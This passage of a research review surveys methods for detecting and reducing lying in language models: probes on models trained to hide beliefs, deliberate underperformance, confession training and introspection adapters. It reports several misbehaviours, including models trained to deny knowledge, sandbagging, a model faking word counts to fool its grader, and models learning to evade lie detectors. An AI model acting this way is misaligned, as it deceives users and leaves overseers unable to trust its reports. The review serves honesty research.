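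*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to conceal something. For most families, it found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model had supposedly learned that its user was female, but in new situations it assumed the user was male 23% of the time. This makes many earlier results hard to interpret, because when a detector found no lies in such a model, the detector may have failed or the model may not have been lying.

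Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models from two closely related 27-billion-parameter models. One of the 13 has learned that its user is a woman and that it must deny knowing this. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes the feminine form "allée". When asked whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, then replies that it has no information.

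The reasoning is strong evidence of a belief, of the kind that Xiao, Wu and colleagues require before diagnosing an honesty bug. But the training examples included written reasoning, so the model could have learned to produce that reasoning too. The researchers also tested the models on new tasks in which the hidden belief was useful but not mentioned. Models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on the other. Models that had learned to do badly at mathematics in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

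They then compared lie detectors on these models and on models simply prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it labels honest, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
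| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

When the lies came from training, the detectors missed most of them or could not separate them from honest replies. This is the most worrying kind of probe error, because the words are false, there is good evidence that the model believes otherwise, and the readout gives no warning. The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest replies more often than not (AUROC 0.75). But its threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot replies, was nearly useless on the new models. Ranking and calibration can therefore fail separately in lie detectors, as they can in correctness predictors.

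The detectors also failed for different reasons. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier did badly on the secrets about gender even when the model was following a prompt, so they seem to struggle with this type of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version but did worse on the trained models, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the signal it relied on.

A fourth method, in which another language model read the reasoning along with the reply, did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is partly an artefact, since they had kept only examples in which the written reasoning revealed the belief. The problem is hard to avoid, because a test of this kind can include only lies that researchers already have some way to detect. Otherwise they couldn't prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says.

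Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four methods detected prompted lies better in more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Nobody yet knows whether this holds for lies that come from training. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may be useful alongside other auditing tools, but can't support a claim such as "there is a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal".

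They did not test correctness predictors, which would face an additional problem with the models that deliberately do badly at mathematics. A predictor trained on such a model's record would accurately give its English answers low scores, but the scores would be just as low for a model that tried its best and couldn't do the mathematics.

### Misleading with true statements

Even a perfect lie detector would miss some dishonesty. In a hearing that led to the US perjury case *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked a businessman whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. That was true, but it wrongly suggested that he had never had personal accounts there.

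Berger (2026) argues in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that truth probes have too narrow a target. In the first of two experiments, three small models had to mislead someone without saying anything false. For each of 97 questions, they could choose an honest, false or misleading reply. For a question about a hippopotamus's diet, the misleading reply was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. With two worked examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-9b chose the misleading reply 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times. Mistral-7B chose it only 22 times, fewer than expected by chance.

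In the second experiment, Berger trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using bare statements for some probes and statements that followed a question in a short dialogue for others. Berger then ran the probes on all three kinds of reply. The table shows how often each probe flagged a reply as false.

| Model | Probe's training | Lies flagged | Misleading replies flagged | Honest replies flagged |
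|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | Bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9b | Bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9b | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The probes trained on bare statements missed around half of the misleading replies, though this was not strictly an error, because those replies were not false. Training on dialogues raised the detection rate for all three models, and Berger suggests that the dialogue-trained probes may have picked up something about deceptiveness. They may also have learned to recognise replies that don't answer the question, such as the remark about predators. If so, they might also flag an honest change of subject, but Berger's data can't be used to check this because all the honest replies answered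 the question.

The flat answer "Wyoming" may mislead the user by suggesting that the model knows the answer, as well as by naming the wrong state. A probe that tested whether the model represented the statement as true would not detect that suggestion. P(IK) is more useful here, since a low score shows that the suggestion is unwarranted, but it can't show that the model was aware of this. Berger proposes looking instead for the model's representation of what its listener believes. A reply would count as deceptive if the model represented it as likely to give the listener a false belief. Zhu and colleagues have found evidence that models represent other agents' beliefs, but Berger acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that these representations play the same role in a model's deception as beliefs do in a person's.

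### Labelling a reply as deceptive

Every detector needs examples labelled as honest or deceptive. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda examined this requirement in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). Berger draws on their argument, as do Cooney and colleagues. A prompt that asks a model to play a role may lead it to adopt the role's beliefs, in which case its false statements aren't lies. A model may also have learned to give a certain reply to a certain cue, without holding any belief that conflicts with the reply. The transcript can look the same in each case.

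A model prompted to lie about geography may not be lying, because it is following an instruction. An actor who recites a false line isn't lying to the audience either. Berger concedes that the models in the hippopotamus test may have been playing a part or picking replies by reflex. Cooney and colleagues accept the same limitation for their prompted examples and use them mainly to compare detectors.

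Smith and colleagues suggest using a model's written reasoning to check its beliefs for now, but note that this won't work for models whose reasoning isn't transparent. It also doesn't help with a reply as short as "Wyoming" if the model wrote no reasoning. A correctness score of 0.18 doesn't show that the model held a conflicting belief when it gave that reply, or that such a belief had some influence on what it did. A researcher would need evidence of both to label the reply deceptive. An accurate judgment of the same claim in another setting would be evidence of the conflicting belief.

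Mistaken labels would do more damage in training than in testing. Cooney and colleagues suggest that developers might use reinforcement learning to make a model confess when asked whether it lied. If the labels counted sincere mistakes as lies, a model that believed its answer of Wyoming was correct would be rewarded for confessing to a lie it hadn't told.

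## Training experiments: making the model say what the readout shows

In the trained case, the model writes that "Wyoming" has only an 18% chance of being right, and no predictor is attached. Xi and colleagues built a real system of this kind in September 2026. They scored a model's answers with a probe, trained a model to state those scores as its confidence, and then removed the probe. They did this because a probe needs access to hidden states, which a text-only interface doesn't provide.

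### Copying the probe's scores into words

They worked with Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, two open models that reason in writing before they answer. First they trained a linear probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict, from the activations just before the final answer, whether that answer would be right. The rest of the procedure had four steps:

1. They sampled 20 responses to each training question. Each response contained some reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence from 1 to 100.
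2. They replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score, and changed any confidence figures in the reasoning to match.
3. A second language model judged whether the wording still suited the new figure, and they kept only responses with the top rating.
4. They fine-tuned the base version of the same model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, on 10,000 of the edited responses.

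In one response, Qwen named York instead of Glasgow as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe scored the answer 0.665, so the edit changed the confidence to 66 but left the hedge "I'm not 100% sure" unchanged.

The table compares the original models with three trained versions. The first learned to state the fraction of its sampled answers that were right, which Kadavath and colleagues treated as the ground truth for P(IK). The second learned to state the probe's score for each response, and the third learned to state the probe's average score over all 20 responses to a question.

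| Model | Source of the stated confidence | ECE, trivia | ECE, three other question sets | AUROC, three other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-14B | Fraction of samples right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-14B | Probe, each response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Qwen3-14B | Probe, question average | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Original model | 0.247 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
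| Ministral-3-8B | Fraction of samples right | 0.123 | 0.251 | 0.734 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Probe, each response | 0.029 | 0.140 | 0.783 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Probe, question average | 0.031 | 0.089 | 0.789 |

The same fine-tuning without the replaced figures left Qwen's error on the other question sets at 0.522, so nearly all the gain came from the probe's numbers.

The probe's scores made better training targets than the fraction of samples that were right, which is odd because the fraction is the more accurate estimate of how well the model does on each training question. Xi and colleagues think this is probably because the probe's score depends only on what the hidden state encodes, so a model can learn to work it out from the question. The fraction also varies for reasons that the hidden state doesn't encode, and the model can only memorise that variation question by question. To test whether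 the probe's ranking mattered, they trained a version of Qwen on targets that ranked the responses as the probe did but took their values from the sampled fractions. This alone reduced the error on the other question sets to 0.145.

If their explanation is right, the trained model has learned to use information it already had, which is what we would want from a sincere report. But the evidence is indirect, because a model could also produce a low figure based on how obscure the question's topic is, as an outside observer would.

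The number is also less specific to "Wyoming" than the sentence suggests. The probe predicted well which questions the model could answer, but it was much worse at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, where Qwen's AUROC was only 0.650. The version trained on question averages had the same target figure for every answer to a question, so it would presumably have given about 18% if it had answered "Idaho". A more accurate sentence would be "I get about 18% of questions like this right", which expresses P(IK).

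After the training, the model still stated high confidence on multiple-choice questions where it picked the same wrong answer however the researchers ordered the options. The probe's score on these questions was also still 0.67. This misplaced confidence is bad for users, but it may not be a failure of honesty, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time may well believe it.

### Rewarding the stated number

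Another approach needs no probe. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs of the kind that earned high rewards. Developers of reasoning models usually give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward. With $Y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

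$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. One might worry that a model would sacrifice accuracy for calibration, by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. A short calculation shows that this doesn't pay. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

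If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that it fails for some other scoring rules. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, a model that gave an answer with an 18% chance of being right and stated 18% confidence would expect a reward of about −0.29. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

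They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on correctness, and with two predictors fitted to the ordinary model afterwards. The separate classifier is a second fine-tuned language model.

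| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

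So a model's words can be more accurate than a probe once training rewards them for accuracy. The comparison puts probes at a slight disadvantage, because this probe read the final layer, and Xi and colleagues found that probes transferred best from the middle layers and got worse towards the output. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

The RLCR model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it gives a confidence score. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a user shouldn't assume that the reasons the model writes down produced its confidence score. *RL-ARC* (2026), a newer method, keeps the same reward and also uses the confidence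 the model expresses during its reasoning.

### Whether the trained number expresses a belief

Training against an answer key rewards a model for stating calibrated confidence, whether or not the stated number matches the model's own credence. Evidence of sincerity therefore has to come from how the number fits with the rest of what the model says and does.

Some of that evidence is encouraging. A coherent agent's confidences in incompatible answers add up to no more than 1. After RLCR, the totals clustered tightly around 1 on HotpotQA, though they often exceeded 1 on other question sets. In Xi and colleagues' trivia tests, Qwen's confidences added up to more than 2 on 33.3% of questions before training and 13.3% after, so the trained model still often gave high confidence to incompatible answers.

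Xi and colleagues also compared the final number with any confidence the model mentioned in its reasoning. With ConfTuner, a rival method that trains only the final number, the two differed by more than 20 points in 28% of the responses that contained both. With their own method, this happened in 0.1%. I would not read much into this difference, because they had edited both figures to match before training.

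Xi and colleagues cite a study by Kumaran which found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. They take this as a reason to replace the stated confidence. It could equally mean that the original, overconfident number was sincere, because it expressed how willing the model was to commit to its answer. If the model also abstained more often after training lowered its stated confidence, that would be better evidence that its credence had changed than the lower numbers alone.

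### Confessions

The methods described so far add a number to the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, about how well its answer followed instructions. When a system message asks for a confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit requirements the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

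In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences although the real counts differed, apparently to fool the grader. In the confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward, even for a model that tricks the grader of its answers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a working solution to a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake one, so that cheating earns more reward on average. Even if the confession grader is just as easy to trick, an honest admission earns more reward as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time, and a model that has cheated can easily show how it did so. This argument fits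 the results of an experiment with an answer grader that was bad at counting words. The model increasingly tricked that grader, while the share of failures it confessed rose to nearly 100%.

The argument is weaker for the rodeo question. A model that guesses "Wyoming" has no trick to confess, and a grader can't easily tell whether it was guessing. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake. A sincere error would therefore normally go unconfessed, as it should. The model could list its doubt about Wyoming as an uncertainty, but the grader would have to judge whether that doubt sounded appropriate without knowing how confident the model was.

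Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. As OpenAI defines it, this rate would also fall if the model misbehaved less often, so it isn't the share of violations that the model hides. In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that when the model had misbehaved, training mostly made it more likely to report a failed requirement and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test in which models do badly on purpose because a high score would prevent their deployment. In that test, the trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say why.

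OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis. If only the developers read them, the user still sees "Wyoming" with no sign of doubt, as in the logged case. But here the model itself has stated the doubt, so it could be honest with the developers and still mislead the user.

### An honest-only channel

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes two ways training on self-reports might work. It might make a model tell the truth where it would otherwise have lied, or it might create a channel that the model uses only for honest statements, whatever it says elsewhere. Marks thinks the second is possible because models already do something similar in their written reasoning, where they sometimes discuss a plan to cheat that they then leave out of the answer.

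Marks's group tested both ideas in a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. Training models to report honestly on unrelated matters raised their average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings, three of which involved models explicitly trained to lie. (*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study, gives 65% for fine-tuning on general honesty data.) To test the separate channel, the researchers marked off a block of the output as honest-only and never rewarded dishonesty in it. They tried giving the block a distinctive style. They also tried training the model to lie in its ordinary replies to the same questions it had to answer truthfully in the block. Neither worked better than making the ordinary replies more honest and adding the block at the time of use. Models lied about the same facts inside the block as outside it.

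According to Marks, correction works only when the training includes situations where the model would otherwise lie. Teaching a model to say that elephants are larger than mice won't make it more honest, because it would have said so anyway. Marks also describes an unpublished control experiment for another study, *Teaching LLMs to self-report their hidden objectives*. The original training included both false answers and honest reports about them. When the researchers kept only the honest reports, the training had almost no effect.

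It is uncertain how far the 52% would apply to ordinary models, because Cooney and colleagues found that models trained to lie often don't verifiably hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding.

Marks doubts that OpenAI's results show an increase in honesty. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave, but perhaps no reason to lie about it afterwards, and GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training. It may only have become more thorough. Boaz Barak and Gabriel Wu, two of the OpenAI researchers, accepted much of this, agreeing that they had not chosen the tests to induce dishonest confessions. Wu reported that even before the training, the model never intentionally left out a violation. But they pointed out that confessions were judged by different instructions in the tests than in training, so the model was probably not just learning to please one grader. Barak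 remained cautiously optimistic about an honest-only channel.

The word-counting experiment drew the most disagreement. Wu sees it as a natural case of dishonesty, because nobody trained the model to deceive the grader and it learned to confess anyway. Marks replied that confessions might have improved even without confession training, as the model became more familiar with its own trick. The OpenAI researchers expect otherwise, but had not run that control. Wu also argued that trying harder to get the right answer is close to being more honest for most purposes. But trying harder is what Bernard Williams calls accuracy, and a model can improve at that without becoming more sincere.

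### Asking a model whether it lied

In August 2026, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues at Anthropic tried a more direct kind of self-report in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings. Like Ren and colleagues, they looked for contradictions between a model's neutral answers and its answers under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

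They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter, using half of the types of lie for training. On those types, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning. More varied training data didn't help. The training did transfer between types of lie that were similar on the surface. For example, a model trained on false claims that it couldn't read pictures made of text characters also did well on deliberately bad chess moves, since both involve pretending to be incapable.

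Models of every size did better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked about themselves. The prompts also differed in format. In their simplest versions, the self-report prompt required a one-letter answer, while the third-person prompt allowed an explanation and a score from 1 to 100. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that models have a private view of their own lies, because reading the transcript seems to have been enough to judge them and being the speaker didn't help.

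Hopkins and colleagues think that reflexive replies and role-play, the difficulties that Smith and colleagues described, may explain part of the failure to generalise. They also suggest that a model may have no access to how it reached its answer. In one setting, earlier examples taught the model that a star marked the right option. When the researchers put the star beside a wrong option, the model chose it and justified the choice from the content of the question. They labelled this a lie, but the process that wrote the justification may have had no information about the star's influence. In that case, the model couldn't have reported the influence, and rewarding it for saying "I lied" would teach it to recognise the situation rather than to be candid.

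### Introspection adapters

A more successful experiment asked models about their habits instead of single answers. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and gave each copy a known behaviour. One copy, for example, added errors when a user asked it to fix spelling. The researchers then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that works with any of the copies, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. If $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ the change that produced copy $i$, and $A$ the adapter, the training minimises

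$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a question about unusual behaviour, $y$ is the true description and $\oplus$ means adding the weights together. A second stage trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that an overlapping group of researchers had built and trained not to confess. An AI investigator using the adapter named the hidden behaviour in one of its ten guesses 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best existing tool that reads a model's internals. The adapter correctly described the hidden behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

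Shenoy and colleagues believe that the adapter brings out an ability the models already have. Much smaller adapters also worked. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations of a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. The researchers don't claim that this amounts to introspection in the strict sense of privileged access. Individual reports are also unreliable, because the adapter often makes a model describe behaviours from the training set that the model doesn't have. With the adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed said so in 33% of responses, but comparable models that did not do this made the same claim in 15.8% of responses. A model trained to exploit its grader's biases admitted to 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and two without it, but never stated their common aim.

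The pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) objects in *LLM Brain Probes vs LLM Behavioural Language* that such adapters are activation probes that output sentences. The adapter's only source of information is the activations, which a probe could read directly, and it passes them through the part of the model that training has shaped most. On this view, putting a readout into words makes it less trustworthy.

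The comparison is partly right, but a linear probe can only detect what its makers trained it to detect, whereas the adapter described behaviours that were absent from its training, including the willingness of seven out of nine secretly retrained models to answer harmful requests. The adapter also uses the model's own ability to turn internal information into language, which brings it closer to speech than the 0.18 is. I think a stronger objection is that the model reports its behaviours only while the adapter is attached, and denies them again if an auditor removes it. The auditor learns something true without making the model that users talk to any more honest.

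### The reporter problem

All of these methods rely on people who can check some of the reports. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens when a model has information that its trainers can't check. Its hypothetical example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show if the system carries out a given plan, and people approve the plan if the forecast looks good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still showed a diamond. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, but the people see only the picture.

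The obvious remedy is to add a "reporter" that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues describe it as a second head that shares most of the predictor's computation, which is also how a value head works. The trainers can teach it only with cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters would get all of those cases right. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human language. The "human simulator" reports what a person who saw the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera fools people, which is when an honest report matters. If the trainers sometimes mislabel cases, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

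A correctness predictor has a mild version of this problem. Because it is trained on graded answers, it could learn to predict either whether an answer is right or whether a grader would mark it right. These nearly always agree for trivia with a good answer key, but they differ when a long argument persuades graders despite a hidden mistake.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* turns the worry into a theorem. Its definition of honesty concerns best guesses. If an agent is asked for the value of some variable $Y$, the answer $y$ is honest when, for every alternative $\hat{y}$,

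$$\Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o)$$

where $M^A$ is the agent's own model of the world and $o$ is the information it has. The main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check what it says about those. They also want to know whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded, so the most they can do is reward answers that match their own best guess.

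Suppose the evaluator guesses from temperature alone and calls every warm day sunny. A capable agent might infer from the rain and wind that a warm day was overcast, but it would get a higher reward for saying "sunny". The first result covers cases like this. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will be dishonest. The second result applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. As long as it would make some in other conditions, a training method that does not favor some equally capable agents over others may produce one that simulates the evaluator. This means that such training does not guarantee honesty, but the theorem includes no estimate of how often it would fail.

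It also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes, and that each question is about the value of one variable. Because the agent answers with a best guess, the definition would need changing to cover a statement such as "18%". A scoring rule like the Brier score makes a forecaster's honest credence the best one to state, but only if the forecaster will receive the score. Developers want the model to remain honest after training, when nobody is scoring its answers, and RLCR doesn't guarantee that either.

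For readouts, the theorem's most important assumption is that feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour. An honest agent and one that simulates the evaluator can give identical answers throughout training, so rewarding answers cannot favour one over the other. Their internal computations might still differ, since the simulator has to work out what the evaluator would think. A training method that could detect this difference could reward the two agents differently, so the theorem would not apply to it. The paper leaves such methods to future work.

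Access to internal states doesn't solve the problem by itself. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, on the theory that a human simulator would ignore that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose between stories that a person would find plausible. Its answers depend on the state but don't report anything the state represents. Using readouts as a training signal is also risky. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training a model against a lie detector can teach it to evade the detector instead of being honest.

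Xi and colleagues' method takes its training targets from activations, but through a probe trained on graded answers, so a systematic error in the grading would pass into the probe and then into what the model says. Developers could instead take the targets from a probe trained on the model's own verdicts, like the one Kumaran and colleagues fitted to Gemma. The stated confidence would then depend less on what graders accept and would be a better candidate for a sincere report. But Gemma confirmed 68% of its wrong answers, so a model trained this way would often tell users, perhaps sincerely, that it was sure of a wrong answer such as "Wyoming".

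## Studies of people: how readers judge machine lies and use displayed confidence

A user who reads "I'm sure it's Wyoming" can't tell whether the model believes it. People still call machines liars, blame them, and decide how much to rely on them. Researchers can measure these responses without settling what the machine believes.

### Whether people say that a machine can lie

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave people a short story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. In the story, a guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he replies that she is not in the hotel. In one version the manager is in her office, while in another she has just gone out without Ken knowing, so his statement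 is true by accident.

Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States and kept the 333 who passed the checks. The table shows how many said that Ken lied and that he intended to deceive the guest. (The figures for intention are calculated from Kneer's regression coefficients.)

| Ken's statement | Ken is | Said he lied | Said he intended to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Human | 92% | 83% |
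| False | Robot | 92% | 85% |
| True by accident | Human | 75% | 97% |
| True by accident | Robot | 64% | 78% |

Participants judged the human and the robot significantly differently only on the intention behind the accidentally true statement. On a seven-point scale, they blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both less when the statement happened to be true. Most agreed with the traditional definition that a true statement can be a lie. When the statement was false, slightly more people said that Ken lied than said he intended to deceive. Those who saw a lie without an intention to deceive may have had in mind an "indifferent lie", told by someone who doesn't care whether the listener is deceived, like Byerly's indifferent husband.

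Kneer wrote the robot's belief into the story, so participants didn't have to decide whether a machine can believe one thing and say another. This limits how far the result applies to "Wyoming". A closer test would describe only the flat answer and the hidden 0.18, then ask participants whether the model had lied.

Kneer argues that the ordinary understanding of minds matters more in practice than stricter philosophical accounts, because it determines how people treat robots. That is a good reason to study it when trying to predict complaints, lawsuits or loss of trust. But the fact that 92% of readers agreed a robot lied can't show that any actual robot has the belief that lying requires.

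Studies of blame are less consistent. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Michael Stuart and Kneer in which a human, a company or a robot chose a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. Participants gave the robot some blame, but less than the human or the company. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people rated how far AI systems should be held responsible for the information they share. The average rating was 3.52 on a five-point scale, only slightly above the midpoint.

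People may also blame a machine's deception on whoever built it. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, 498 people each read about one of three robots. One had a hidden camera, one pretended to feel pain and avoided work, and one told a woman with Alzheimer's that her late husband would soon be home. Participants found the hidden camera the most deceptive and approved of it least. According to *Digital deception*, a news report on the study, participants often blamed the developers or owners for the deceptions they found unacceptable.

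The researchers put the hidden camera in a category that covers any design that conceals a robot's capacity or internal state, which could include a correctness score that is logged for developers but hidden from users. But participants may have objected only to being secretly filmed, so the result is weak evidence of how users would react to such a score.

### Whether people expect chatbots to follow the rules of assertion

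A direct test would give people the same unsupported claim from a chatbot and from a person, and ask whether each should have made it. Kneer leads a European project that is running such comparisons, but the project's page, HERA's *NIHAI*, lists the papers on these comparisons as still in preparation. The project has already found that people don't always judge AI and humans alike. In hard moral trade-offs, participants were more likely to want an AI system to choose the fair option even when it didn't produce the greatest overall benefit. So the hotel study isn't enough to conclude that people apply the rules of assertion equally to both.

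Surveys about "deceptive" chatbots don't show what users would call a lie. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, 220 people reported that the misleading information they most often got from ChatGPT was oversimplified or out of date. The researchers counted such output as deceptive whatever its cause, so the answers only show what users encounter.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer and later told them whether it was right. Most participants also saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence, and among them, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale after they learned the answer was right and fell by 1.42 after they learned it was wrong. People therefore keep track of a chatbot's credibility, as Butlin and Viebahn's account of assertion requires of an audience. This is indirect evidence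 that people hold chatbots to the rules of assertion, but it doesn't show that they do, because people would also track the credibility of Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer.

People may even read more confidence into a flat answer when it comes from a machine. Colombatto and Fleming's *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems* reports seven experiments in which people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to a human who behaved identically. The effect appeared for visual judgments and general knowledge, was smaller for more subjective decisions about emotions, and depended on what people already believed about the abilities of humans and AI systems. If a plain sentence signals that the speaker knows, as van Elswyk holds, then "Wyoming" probably signals it more strongly when a chatbot writes it.

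### What readers infer from a model's text

The best-known measurement of this problem is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. In the study, 301 people each read 40 answers from a model, along with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's own probability estimates.

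That number came from token probabilities for multiple-choice questions and from P(True) for trivia, neither of which involves a trained head. The table compares how well the readout and the readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones when the model wrote explanations in its usual style.

| Model and questions | Answers right | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
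| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance, so most of the information in the readout did not reach them. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may partly explain the overestimate, because the researchers selected them to cover the whole range of model confidence and so included more doubtful answers than a user would normally see. This selection can't explain the poor AUROC, which depends only on ranking.

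In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of their actual confidence. They also varied the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the stated confidence, in about nine words.

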